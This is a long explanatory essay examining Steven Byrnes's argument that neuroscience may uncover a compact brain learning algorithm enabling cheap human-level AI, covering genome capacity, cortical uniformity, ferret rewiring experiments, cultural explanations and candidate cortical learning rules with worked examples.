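# What would follow if neuroscience worked out how the brain learns, well enough to build human-level AI

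## The argument and the background it needs

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that would learn by the same main principles as the human brain. It would be ordinary software running on ordinary computer chips, and it would not copy any particular person's brain or the cells inside it. Nobody yet knows those principles in enough detail to build one. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, a foundation in California, has argued that somebody probably will. He expects the principles to be fairly simple, and he thinks a machine using them could run on hardware that a hobbyist can afford. Most people who plan for advanced AI focus on a few companies with enormous data centres, and Byrnes thinks they are preparing for the wrong event.

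Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can learn and do nearly all the intellectual work a capable human can, including long projects that nobody manages for it. Doing such projects unmanaged is the demanding part of this definition. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, describes as a test case an AI that writes a business plan, founds the company and grows it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue, with no human stepping in. He thinks today's large language models fall far short of this. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind current chatbots, is a neural network that developers first train to predict human text and usually train further by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score.

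The word "learn" in the definition matters too. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) distinguishes an AGI by its ability to work out things it does not know. A system that started with no knowledge of cryptocurrency would still count as an AGI if it could then master the subject.

### The learning algorithm and the learned model

"How the brain works" can mean at least three things. The first is how evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. The second is the within-lifetime learning algorithm that evolution produced, the rules by which a brain changes itself through experience between conception and death. The third is the learned model that this algorithm produces, which is all the knowledge and skill stored in an adult's synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another).

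A small neural network illustrates the difference. Suppose it has to read handwritten digits from pictures of 28 × 28 pixels. The 784 pixel values feed a layer of 1,000 simple units, those feed another 1,000, and those feed ten outputs, one for each digit. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit drives the next. The weights, plus one adjustable offset per unit, come to 1,796,010 numbers. The computer first sets these numbers at random, and the network gets about one digit in ten right, no better than guessing.

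Then the training code runs. It shows the network a picture, compares the output with the correct answer, works out for each weight whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, and nudges the weight in the direction that helps:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the size of the error and $\eta$ is a small step size. The code repeats this update many thousands of times, after which the network classifies nearly all the digits correctly. With a standard software library, the procedure takes perhaps twenty lines of code.

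Those twenty lines are the learning algorithm, and the 1.8 million numbers are the learned model. A student can understand the algorithm in an afternoon. Nobody can say what each number in the model is for, and nobody has to, since no human wrote them. The same code, given labelled pictures of shoes and shirts, produces a different model that sorts clothes.

In this comparison, the programmer stands in for evolution. She chose the layers, the step size and the measure of error, but set no weights by hand. Byrnes similarly describes parts of the brain as "learning from scratch", meaning that their outputs are useless at first and become useful only through learning. Those parts can still have a lot of innate structure. The comparison could fail because evolution could also have set some of the weights, and most people who reject Byrnes's picture think it did.

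Six parts of the brain come up repeatedly in the argument:

- The cortex, the folded outer sheet, learns to predict what the senses will deliver and handles perception, language, planning and deliberate movement.
- The hippocampus, a curled strip at the cortex's inner edge, stores single events quickly and helps an animal find its way.
- The striatum, deep in the forebrain, uses past reward to influence which actions, and perhaps which thoughts, go ahead.
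- The cerebellum, at the back of the head, learns fast predictions that keep movements smooth and well timed.
- The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, regulates the body and generates drives such as hunger and thirst.
- The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, runs breathing and many reflexes and houses most of the neurons that broadcast reward signals.

Byrnes counts the first four among the parts that learn. He treats the hypothalamus and brainstem as mostly innate, and calls them the Steering Subsystem because they supply the rewards that steer everything else. Similarly, a program that learns chess by playing itself contains some fixed code that recognises checkmate and awards the point.

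### Two neighbouring projects

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular person's brain. Technicians would scan its neurons and synapses to produce a map called a connectome, and a computer would simulate the result. For the digit reader, this would mean copying the 1.8 million weights without needing to know how they were learned. A successful emulation would start with the donor's memories, whereas a brain-like AGI would start about as ignorant as a newborn.

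Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to come before whole-brain emulation. In the discussion under his post *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), he doubts that even a scan of every neuron and synapse would reproduce a person faithfully, because some circuits, especially in the brainstem, may depend on half-analogue effects or on glia (non-neuronal cells).

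Neuromorphic chips have components that behave somewhat like neurons, typically by sending brief spikes instead of continuous numbers. A brain-like AGI could run on these chips or on ordinary ones. Byrnes sees no sign that neuromorphic chips will matter for AGI. One commenter disagreed, arguing that AGI would need spiking hardware to get anywhere near the brain's efficiency in power and space, at least in robots with human-sized heads, but granted that the first scalable AGI would probably run on conventional machines.

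Byrnes replied that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much power as a brain before its hourly electricity cost reached his local minimum wage. This is roughly right, since a brain uses about 20 watts and 10,000 times that is 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

### How much of the brain a builder has to understand

Many neuroscientists think understanding the brain will take centuries. Byrnes agrees, but he doesn't think AGI will take that long. A scheme from the British neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) helps explain how he can hold both views. Marr separated three levels of explanation for a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine works out and why that is useful, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts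 that carry out the steps. For example, a cash register adds up prices (computational), does so digit by digit, carrying the one (algorithmic), and may use gears or transistors (implementation). Someone building a rival cash register needs to understand the first two levels but can choose different parts.

The 2020 post makes essentially this argument about brains. Its main example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about thirty neurons in lobsters and crabs that drives rhythmic movements of the gut. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for decades and still cannot fully explain how the cells produce the rhythm. But its function is just to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do in a line of code.

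Byrnes expects the implementation level to be full of such complications, because evolution uses whatever physical side effects happen to help. He cites a 1996 experiment in which the engineer Adrian Thompson used artificial selection to design a circuit from 37 logic gates. The circuit worked, apparently helped by stray electrical coupling between its parts, but it behaved differently on nominally identical chips.

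So a builder has to understand the algorithmic level, guided by the computational level above it. Byrnes thinks this is feasible because a useful circuit must be useful for some reason, and a person should be able to state that reason and then program it. He is confident of this for the cortex but much less so for the hypothalamus and brainstem, where the only explanation for an instinct might be that it helped in 500 ancestral situations and hurt in 499 others. He even expects human intelligence to be easier to understand than the complete nervous system of a microscopic worm, because researchers know which human abilities they have to explain, while any quirk of any cell in the worm might be an adaptation or an accident.

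However, the lobster example is a favorable one for his case. The ganglion clearly makes a rhythm, and programmers already knew how to make rhythms. With the cortex, people can describe the task in general terms (learn to predict, and use the predictions to act well), but they can't write the code. *Foom & Doom 1* acknowledges that dozens of theories about what the cortex's layers do contradict one another, and that the simulations built on them are toys. Marr's distinction removes a great deal of biology from the job, but it is still an open question how hard the rest is.

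### From Mountcastle to Byrnes

The idea that there is one algorithm to find goes back to Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University. In a 1978 essay, he proposed that the cortex repeats the same basic circuit across its whole surface and performs the same basic operation everywhere. If so, a patch of cortex handles vision because its input comes from the eyes, and it would handle sound if it were wired to the ears instead.

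Jeff Hawkins, the engineer behind the PalmPilot handheld computer, built his popular book *On Intelligence* (2004) around Mountcastle's proposal and co-founded a company, Numenta, to turn it into software. Hawkins reads Mountcastle as allowing for plenty of local variation within a common plan, and he never claimed that all cortex is identical.

Byrnes adopted the idea of a common algorithm but paid much more attention to the systems around it. His series on brain-like AGI safety first appeared in early 2022, and the 2026 revision keeps its central claim that the brain runs a form of reinforcement learning nobody has yet invented for machines, with rewards that come from the hypothalamus and brainstem. Anyone who built such a system would have to write its reward function, the code that determines what counts as good. Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write one that would keep the system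 from being indifferent to human welfare. He believes the research programme can succeed, but hopes it won't until somebody has a safety plan.

### The argument in five premises

Byrnes does not set out his case as a numbered list, but it comes apart into five claims.

1. Human ability comes from within-lifetime learning. The same brain design that served on the African savannah went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, with no redesign in between. Byrnes names evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides as likely opponents, since they hold that the cortex comes with specialised innate modules.

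2. The learning algorithm is compact. Byrnes relies here on the uniformity of the cortex, and for readers who doubt that, on the point that the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome.

3. People can discover it. Compactness does not guarantee this, because a short answer can take a very long time to find. Byrnes compares the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that has carried a $1 million prize for years and still has no proof. The comparison answers the objection that somebody would have found a better kind of AI by now if it existed, but it does so at a price, since it gives no reason to expect the discovery soon.

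4. The algorithm can run on available hardware. Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* puts a ceiling of $10^{14}$ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) on what a human-level system needs, close to the $8.3 \times 10^{13}$ of a single high-end gaming card. A reader objected that signals in the brain are sparse and that such cards run neural circuits in a fundamentally different way, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

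5. The algorithm supplies what AI now lacks. Byrnes thinks LLMs are the wrong class of algorithm and will never manage the billion-dollar company, however much developers add to them. The author of Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also expects neuroscience to help AI, but for a different reason. On that account AI researchers have already largely mastered architectures and learning rules, and what they can still take from the brain is its training signals. If so, the valuable discovery might lie in the innate reward circuitry, with the cortex's algorithm adding rather little.

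Byrnes draws several predictions from these premises. *Foom & Doom 1* says that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away, though he treats these numbers as rough. Once the method is known, it says, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, perhaps on a single gaming card. He expects AI to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in zero to two years. By superintelligence he means AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field.

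The full set of consequences needs all five premises. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 33%. Some of the consequences could still follow if one premise failed. If the fourth fails and the algorithm needs a data centre, AGI might still arrive by this route, but the same few companies as today would build it. If the third fails, the brain's compact algorithm would remain undiscovered, perhaps for a century. If LLMs reach AGI first, a possibility that Byrnes rejects but concedes he could be wrong about, the first four premises could all be true but would matter much less. The whole argument also depends on whether a compact learning algorithm exists, which depends on how much of an adult's ability the genome could have specified in advance.

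## Whether human ability comes from a compact learning algorithm

Byrnes thinks that the cortex, the extended striatum and the cerebellum learn from scratch, and that the hypothalamus and brainstem do not. He uses "cortex" broadly, to include the hippocampus and part of the amygdala (a cluster of cells involved in fear) as well as the folded outer sheet. The extended striatum is the striatum plus some neighbouring structures, such as the nucleus accumbens, that grow from the same embryonic tissue. He puts the cortex and striatum at about 80% of the brain's volume, the cerebellum at about 10%, and everything that learns from scratch at over 90%. His original total was 96%, but in 2024 he removed the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex, and the pallidum, parts of which he now regards as an extension of the brainstem.

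Byrnes often describes these regions as useless "at birth", which is shorthand, since a fetus already has sounds, movements and signals from its own body to learn from.

The cortex is still not a blank slate, because the genome has to build the learning algorithm, connect the right regions, set how fast each region learns, and supply the signals that indicate whether a region has done well or badly. Learned behaviour can also be innate in the everyday sense. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but doesn't encode how to sing one. The bird learns the song of its species by trial and error, without copying other birds. Some behaviour needs no learning at all. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes them run.

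Neuroscientists have not settled whether Byrnes is right, and few of them discuss the question in these terms. In *A new version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" is out!*, he counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among his probable allies, along with many others who model the brain as a neural network. He expects opposition from the evolutionary psychologists and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum.

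The hypothesis is also too weak to support the second premise. Byrnes grants that 50,000 patches of cortex could run 50,000 very different learning algorithms and still learn from scratch. Anyone building a brain-like AGI would then have to discover all 50,000. His case for a compact algorithm therefore has to rest on either the size of the genome or the uniformity of the cortex.

### What the size of the genome shows

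The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to write down, so the whole genome holds at most

$$3 \times 10^{9} \times 2 \text{ bits} = 6 \times 10^{9} \text{ bits} \approx 750 \text{ megabytes}.$$

An adult brain has roughly $10^{14}$ synapses. Storing a single bit for each would take about 17,000 times the capacity of the genome. A full wiring list would take about 600,000 times that capacity, because each synapse's entry would need about 36 bits to identify one neuron among 86 billion. So the genome cannot specify the brain's connections one by one.

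That much is true, but 750 megabytes can hold a very long algorithm. At 50 bytes a line, it is 15 million lines of code, compared with twenty for the digit reader. The part that matters for the brain must be smaller, since the same genome also has to build organs such as the liver, and much of it has no known function. But DNA can be short partly because it doesn't have to encode the laws of chemistry. A gene specifies the sequence of a protein, and physics determines how the protein folds. A programmer who wanted to simulate a growing embryo would have to write that physics into the program. Byrnes can fairly reply that the program needs only the algorithm, not the embryo, but then the genome no longer puts a strict limit on the program's length.

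A bigger gap in the argument is that a short description can produce a lot of useful structure without any learning. Suppose the programmer of the digit reader writes down nine numbers as a 3 × 3 patch of weights that responds to vertical edges, and has the computer copy the patch to all 676 positions where it fits in the picture. The network then has 6,084 working connections before any training. Evolution could have produced structure in the visual cortex the same way, and structure elsewhere through more elaborate versions of this process.

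The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made roughly this case in "A critique of pure learning" (2019). Many animals can do impressive things too soon after birth to have learned them, so he concluded that the genome must carry compressed rules for wiring circuits that already work. He calls the limit on the genome's capacity the genomic bottleneck. In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and others tested the idea on artificial networks. As the genome, they used a second, much smaller network that took labels for any two neurons and produced the weight of the connection between them. This compressed the original network by several orders of magnitude, and the resulting networks could sometimes do their task almost as well before any training as a fully trained network. On harder problems, the inherited wiring also helped them learn new tasks.

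Byrnes objects that Zador's paper lumps the whole brain together and never considers that the cortex might differ completely from the brainstem. This is a good answer for newborn animals, because a foal that stands up within hours of birth might be using its brainstem to do it. Byrnes also rejects what some researchers call "evolutionary pretraining", the idea that the cortex starts life like an already trained network. One of his reasons is that the finest wiring in several regions looks random to him. If it is, evolution had no fixed connections there to set in advance.

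He may be right about the wiring, but the Shuvaev experiment means that nobody can settle the matter by counting bits. The experiment also doesn't address the more interesting human abilities, such as calculus. Evolution can only compress skills that were useful for many generations in a row, like seeing edges or recognising faces, so even a heavily pretrained cortex would have to learn calculus, which no one's ancestors needed. Pretraining might help it learn faster, in which case a builder who copied only the learning rule would end up with a system that learns slowly.

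### Whether the cortex is uniform

If the genome does not show that the algorithm is compact, the uniformity of the cortex might. Byrnes predicts that a researcher who really understands how one area of the cortex works will be well on her way to understanding every other area. He also uses uniformity to support the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, because he cannot see how areas that all run one algorithm could do such different jobs without learning them. Engineers can likewise train the same kind of network to produce text, music or the movements of a robot.

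Experiments on ferrets come closest to a direct test. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) cut off the auditory part of the thalamus from its normal input in newborn ferrets. Fibres from the eyes then grew into it, and it relayed visual signals to the auditory cortex through its unchanged connections.

Later the team showed the animals striped patterns at various angles and filmed the surface of the cortex, where active tissue reflects light slightly differently. In normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to edges at one angle, and cells with similar preferences sit together in patches. Patches for all the angles meet at some points, like the blades of a pinwheel. The auditory cortex of all four rewired ferrets also had patches and pinwheels, and its cells were as sharply tuned as those in normal visual cortex. The researchers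 got no visual response from the auditory cortex of two unoperated ferrets.

The rewired cortex had a cruder layout than normal visual cortex, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre against 4.5 in three normal animals. But its internal wiring had also changed. An injected tracer labelled about twelve clusters of connected cells in both rewired and visual cortex, and only about four in ordinary auditory cortex.

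The same laboratory tested whether ferrets could use these signals. The researchers trained the animals to respond to light and sound, then presented lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covered. The ferrets responded as if they had seen something rather than heard it. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than normal ferrets.

This would be hard to explain if hearing and vision ran on unrelated circuits. However, the rewired cells responded more weakly than cells in visual cortex, and each responded to a larger area of the scene. Mriganka Sur, who led the work, said in MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn to 'see'* that the environment does not "write on a blank slate". His laboratory later found that a chemical gradient already present in the auditory thalamus helps fibres arriving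 from the eye to sort themselves. Some of the order in the rewired brain therefore came from the genes. The experiment also only swapped one sense for another, and nobody has shown that the auditory cortex could take over planning.

Byrnes treats such differences between areas as settings of one algorithm, and he cites a second piece of anatomical evidence. Most human cortex has six layers, but some parts, including the hippocampus, have only three. Zones with intermediate layering lie between the two types, and the change is fairly smooth. He argues that two unrelated algorithms would not blend like this, since no useful program lies halfway between one that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles. But an engineer can gradually shrink some layers of a neural network to nothing and have a working network at every step.

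This is a clever argument, but it would be stronger if anyone knew that the intermediate zones run an intermediate algorithm, and not just that they look intermediate. The hippocampus is a difficult case for Byrnes because most neuroscientists think it stores events after one exposure, which six-layered cortex does badly. There is also a risk of attributing every difference anyone finds to "settings". If much of human ability depends on those differences, the common algorithm could be the easy part of the problem, even if it exists.

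### What the cortex can do before it has learned

If the cortex starts out useless, something else must run a newborn's behaviour. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who study how infants learn to move, argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and acquires it slowly over the first year and beyond. They accused other researchers of repeatedly crediting the cortex with things the brainstem does. O'Reilly relies on a 1991 paper by John Morton and Mark Johnson, who concluded that structures below the cortex mainly control what newborns perceive and do.

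Blumberg and Adolph's claim is about movement, but the cortex could make sense of what an infant sees before it controls the arms. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reported on brain scans of infants in which activity in part of the visual cortex appeared to distinguish 12 categories of object, including birds and trees, by two months of age. This result fits either side of the debate, because a two-month-old has already had perhaps 500 waking hours to learn. But few babies have seen many birds by then, so the scans may be picking up general differences in shape and texture.

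The classic evidence for innate wiring is that cells in the visual cortex prefer edges at particular angles even in young animals that have never seen anything because experimenters kept their eyelids shut. A commenter trained in cognitive science raised this as a problem for Byrnes's hypothesis. Byrnes asked whether it was still true without retinal waves, bursts of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina before the animal can see. A wave has an edge and a direction, so it could train the cortex much as a moving object would. The commenter replied that blocking the waves damages the visual cortex about as badly as having no eyes. In mutant mice whose waves are less orderly, the cells respond abnormally and the mice fail to follow moving stripes.

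So the objection ended up almost supporting the idea. But the waves are innate, so the genome provides training material as well as a training procedure. This is a minor problem for someone building an AI, who can show the system real video from the start.

Sharma and colleagues noted in the ferret paper that ocular dominance columns, the stretches of visual cortex that favour one eye over the other, can form even when input from the retina is missing from an early stage. This is a harder case for Byrnes, though he could call the columns architecture, part of the layout that evolution set in advance. He could say the same of nearly any structure that forms without neural activity, and call the rest learned. Stronger evidence against him would be a patch of cortex that does something useful for the animal before any activity, in the womb or after birth, could have trained it.

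The commenter's broader worry was that a child has so much to learn in the time available that some head start might be strictly necessary. He pointed to convolutional networks, which engineers invented because networks with every unit connected to every pixel were poor at recognising images. Byrnes thought this example supported his own view, because a convolutional network also starts with random weights. In the digit reader, a first layer of 32 small patches would need 288 weights instead of the original design's 784,000, because the programmer has assumed that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. Those assumptions are innate knowledge built into the design instead of the weights.

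By the end, the two held fairly similar views. The commenter accepted that a program that learns from scratch could end up doing what the brain does, but he expected its specification to contain a lot of hard-coded detail. If he is right, the second premise could be false even if the cortex learns from scratch.

### Whether culture does the work

All of this assumes that human achievement comes from individual human brains. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes supports that assumption by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Not much evolution separates the two species, yet only humans have built rockets. Human brains are about three times as large, but a few million years is too short for evolution to add specialised circuits for physics, accounting and law, which nobody practised during most of that time anyway. He concludes that a general ability to learn explains the difference.

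Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, attributes the same gap to culture. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes his view that human brilliance comes from communities that share information and hand it down over generations. Cooking with fire is one of the oldest examples. In *What Makes Us Smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) extend this to political, legal and scientific institutions, which they think can make a crowd wiser than its members. Henrich's favourite evidence is lost explorers, who had good brains but lacked local knowledge. He thinks small-brained monkeys would survive better than people in the Darién jungle, between Panama and Colombia, if both were new to it.

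The dates also support his argument. People with more or less modern anatomy have existed for around 300,000 years but have farmed for only about 12,000. Byrnes himself says the brain did not change in between, so the brain alone cannot have been enough to produce farming.

Byrnes replies that culture needs a certain kind of learner. Billions of humans over thousands of years produced language, science and a $100 trillion economy, and he thinks billions of today's LLMs would not have. He argues that a society of brain-like AGIs could do it because a society of humans can, and he is happy to call that whole society one AGI.

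Something innate in humans lets them absorb culture, as experiments with apes show. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a baby chimpanzee named Gua and raised her alongside their infant son. She was exposed to much the same culture as he was but never spoke. This was partly because of her vocal tract, but apes that people later taught to sign also learned very little grammar, though they did pick up vocabulary.

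What sets humans apart, however, might be their innate drives rather than their learning algorithm. Henrich argues that human ancestors began to accumulate culture well over a million years ago, and that genes and culture have shaped each other ever since. A million years is about 40,000 generations, long enough for evolution to favour children who watch skilled adults and copy them carefully. If this disposition to copy explains most of the difference, a builder who had only the cortex's algorithm would get a system that is clever but doesn't pay attention to its teachers.

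Lupyan and colleagues (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, attribute much of human intelligence to language. Words give people compact ways to think about hard-to-grasp things, such as exact numbers, and each generation inherits the words that earlier ones worked out. They think any sufficiently powerful learner, biological or artificial, will acquire a compressed model of the world if it takes in enough language. To the extent that this is true, LLMs already have access to the main source of human intelligence, and the brain's algorithm has less to add. But Byrnes could still be right that the algorithm matters, because the claim covers only sufficiently powerful learners, and the chimpanzee Gua was not one.

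People also had to create language in the first place, and the closest thing to a record of how that happens comes from Nicaragua. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans grew up apart from each other and used homesign, gestures that each family made up. Then new schools in Managua brought many deaf children together. The teachers had little success teaching them Spanish, while the children pooled their gestures. Over the following years, younger children who joined them turned the mixture into Nicaraguan Sign Language, which has its own grammar.

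Byrnes takes the Nicaraguan case as proof that children do more than imitate. He says an LLM that had never seen a grammatical sentence in training would not start producing them, though he offers this as a thought experiment. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the children wanted things from each other, while an LLM in its first stage of training only predicts text. Evolutionary psychologists such as Pinker have long cited the same children as evidence for an innate language instinct, the sort of specialised module that Byrnes wants to do without. The case cannot decide between them, because both sides expect children to invent grammar.

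The way new languages emerge is evidence against the idea that one brilliant person could create a full language alone. Arnon, Carmel and Fisher (2025) reviewed research on homesign, new sign languages and laboratory experiments on language evolution, and they stress that linguistic structure depends on people interacting and passing the language on. A single deaf child in a hearing family gets some way towards a language, but it took a community and several waves of learners to produce a full one.

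A brain-like AGI would not have to repeat that history, because it could read. Henrich's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that one copy would soon outclass humanity than to the claim that such a machine would work. If he is right, a single human-level copy should be about as capable as one well-read person, and most of the extra power should come from running many copies that share what they learn.

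## How the cortex might learn

If the cortex does run one learning algorithm, or a few, any such algorithm has to deal with credit assignment, a problem that arises in every network with many connections. When the network gets something wrong, the algorithm has to determine which connections should change and in which direction.

One solution is trial and error. In the digit reader, the computer could nudge a single weight, check whether the error shrinks, and go on to the next. Testing every weight once would take about 1.8 million runs of the network, for one small improvement. Backpropagation, which trains nearly all modern neural networks, works out which way to adjust every weight with one run forwards and one backwards, and the backward run takes only about twice as much computation as the forward one.

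Brains have something like the slow method. Chemicals such as dopamine reach large groups of neurons at once and can strengthen whatever has just led to a reward. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, the MIT neuroscientist Mark Harnett says this works but is inefficient, because every neuron gets the same signal. Many theories of the cortex therefore propose ways to give each neuron its own error signal.

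### Backpropagation with four units

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because it has hurt its ear. The next time it sees the river, it should expect less sound but the same smell of salmon.

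A network of four units can hold these expectations. Let $x$ be the sight of the river, $h$ a hidden unit, $s$ the expected sound and $m$ the expected smell, with

$$h = wx, \qquad s = ah, \qquad m = bh.$$

If $x$ and all three weights equal 1, then $h$, $s$ and $m$ are also 1. The bear actually hears 0 and smells 1, so the error in the sound is $e_s = 1 - 0 = 1$ and the error in the smell is $e_m = 1 - 1 = 0$. Taking half the sum of the squared errors as the quantity to reduce, backpropagation changes the weights by

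$$\Delta a = -\eta\, e_s h, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta\, e_m h, \qquad \Delta w = -\eta\,(a e_s + b e_m)\,x.$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.2, $a$ and $w$ both fall to 0.8 and $b$ stays at 1. On the next visit $h$ is 0.8, the expected sound is 0.64 and the expected smell is 0.8. So the bear's expectation of smelling salmon has fallen by a fifth, although that expectation was correct. More visits would repair this, but the bear might skip the river in the meantime.

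The updates for $a$ and $b$ are easy to imagine in a brain. The synapse $a$ joins the hidden neuron to the sound neuron, so the activity $h$ is present on one side of it and the error $e_s$ could be present on the other. The update for $w$ is harder to imagine, because it depends on $a$ and $b$, which are the strengths of synapses on other cells. If $a$ were −1 instead of 1, $w$ would have to go up instead of down, so without those strengths even the sign of the update could be wrong.

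Synapses mostly carry signals one way, so the error cannot simply travel back along the connections that carried the signal forward. The brain would need a separate return pathway whose strengths equal $a$ and $b$ and keep matching them as they change. This is the weight transport problem. Another objection is that a computer runs the forward and backward passes at different times, and nobody has seen the cortex stop perceiving in order to learn. The areas of the cortex also don't form a neat stack of layers.

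*‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) still argues that the brain does a version of backpropagation. Its main evidence is that experimenters have found neurons in humans, monkeys, mice and birds that respond to a mismatch between what the animal expected and what it got. The paper argues that if the cortex has error cells, and all its neurons can learn, it should use those errors as fully as possible, and that backpropagation is the most efficient known way to do so. This is reasonable but far from conclusive, since cells that respond to surprise would also be useful just for directing attention.

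### Random return connections

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and three colleagues published a surprisingly simple answer to the weight transport problem. The return weights don't have to match the forward ones. In their method, feedback alignment, the network sends the errors back through fixed random weights $B_s$ and $B_m$:

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,(B_s e_s + B_m e_m)\,x.$$

The output weights change as before. The forward weights adapt to the random return weights, so the method works even when a return weight has the wrong sign, which happens about half the time.

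In a simple example, a single output should be 1, $w$ and $a$ both start at 0, and the return weight is −0.5. The error is $0 - 1 = -1$. With a step size of 0.2, $w$ changes by $-0.2 \times (-0.5) \times (-1) = -0.1$, while $a$ stays at 0 because the hidden activity was 0. In the second round the hidden activity is −0.1, so $a$ changes by $-0.2 \times (-1) \times (-0.1) = -0.02$, and $w$ falls again to −0.2. Both weights are now negative, so their product is positive and the output has started to rise towards 1. Because the forward weight $a$ has taken on the sign of the return weight, the initially arbitrary feedback now has the correct sign.

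In a large network the match is only partial, but learning still reduces the network's error as long as the signal each layer receives points less than 90 degrees away from the one backpropagation would send. Lillicrap's networks learned to read handwritten digits about as well as networks trained with backpropagation.

If the cortex learns by this method, the forward connections between two areas need not mirror the feedback connections in a young animal, but they should come to resemble them as the animal learns. In the strict version of the method, the feedback synapses also never change, which would be easy to refute if anyone could identify those synapses.

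### Changing the activity before the weights

Predictive coding starts from a different idea, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard applied to the visual cortex in 1999. Each level of the network predicts the activity of the next, and separate cells carry the difference between the prediction and what happens. In the bear's network there are three such differences:

$$\varepsilon_h = h - wx, \qquad \varepsilon_s = s - ah, \qquad \varepsilon_m = m - bh.$$

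Here $s$ and $m$ stand for what the bear really hears and smells. The network as a whole reduces an "energy", which is half the sum of the squared errors:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\varepsilon_h^2 + \varepsilon_s^2 + \varepsilon_m^2\right).$$

Song and colleagues describe an equivalent machine in which neurons are nodes that slide up and down on posts, connections are rods, and errors are springs. When someone fixes the nodes at both ends, the ones in between slide until the springs are as relaxed as they can be. In the equations, the hidden activity follows the slope of the energy:

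$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial h} = -\varepsilon_h + a\varepsilon_s + b\varepsilon_m.$$

With $s = 0$, $m = 1$ and all the weights at 1, the right-hand side is $2 - 3h$, so the hidden activity falls from 1 and settles at 2/3. The errors are then −1/3 for the hidden unit, −2/3 for the sound and +1/3 for the smell. Only now do the weights change:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,\varepsilon_h x, \qquad \Delta a = \eta\,\varepsilon_s h, \qquad \Delta b = \eta\,\varepsilon_m h.$$

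With a step size of 0.2, $w$ becomes 0.933, $a$ becomes 0.911 and $b$ rises to 1.044. On the next visit the bear expects a sound of 0.85 and a smell of 0.975.

For a fair comparison, backpropagation should use a smaller step that also brings the sound to 0.85. The smell then falls to 0.92, a loss about three times as large as with predictive coding. Predictive coding does better because when the hidden activity drops, the predicted smell falls below what the bear is actually smelling. This produces a new error that strengthens $b$ and makes up for most of the damage.

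Song and colleagues call this prospective configuration. The network first finds the activity it ought to have had, and then changes its weights to make that activity more likely. Backpropagation does these things in the reverse order. Researchers had long treated predictive coding as an approximation to backpropagation, and the two are closely related. If the hidden unit in the example kept its original activity of 1 while the errors passed back, the weight changes would be identical to those of backpropagation. Song and colleagues point out that earlier proofs of equivalence assumed an infinitely weak or infinitely brief correcting signal, so the activity did not change. They think the method works well because the activity does change.

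They measure interference by the cosine of the angle between the direction the outputs move and the direction they should move, which is 1 when the outputs move straight toward the target. In the two matched steps above, it is 0.89 for backpropagation and 0.99 for predictive coding. The gap persists in larger random networks, and backpropagation gets worse as layers are added, because each layer changes without allowing for the changes in the others. In an image classification task with 15 layers, the error on new pictures fell faster with prospective configuration. Prospective configuration also did better when the network had to update after every example, learn from few examples, or learn several tasks in turn.

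Animals face those conditions, and a brain-like AGI would too. The researchers also tuned the step size separately for each method, which makes the comparison fairer. But they count each weight update as one iteration and leave out the settling. In a brain the neurons could all settle at once, but on a computer settling takes many rounds of arithmetic per example, so a method that needs fewer examples may not need less computing time.

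The method does not fully solve the weight transport problem either. All three weight updates use only quantities from the two cells that the synapse joins, which is an improvement. But the equation for $dh/dt$ still contains $a$ and $b$, so the error cells must send signals back to the hidden cell with the same strengths as the forward connections. Max and colleagues list this copying of weights among the weaknesses of Rao and Ballard's model. The forward and return synapses join the same two cells, so both could change by the same amount. If all weights also decayed slowly, any initial difference between them would fade, which would partly solve the problem.

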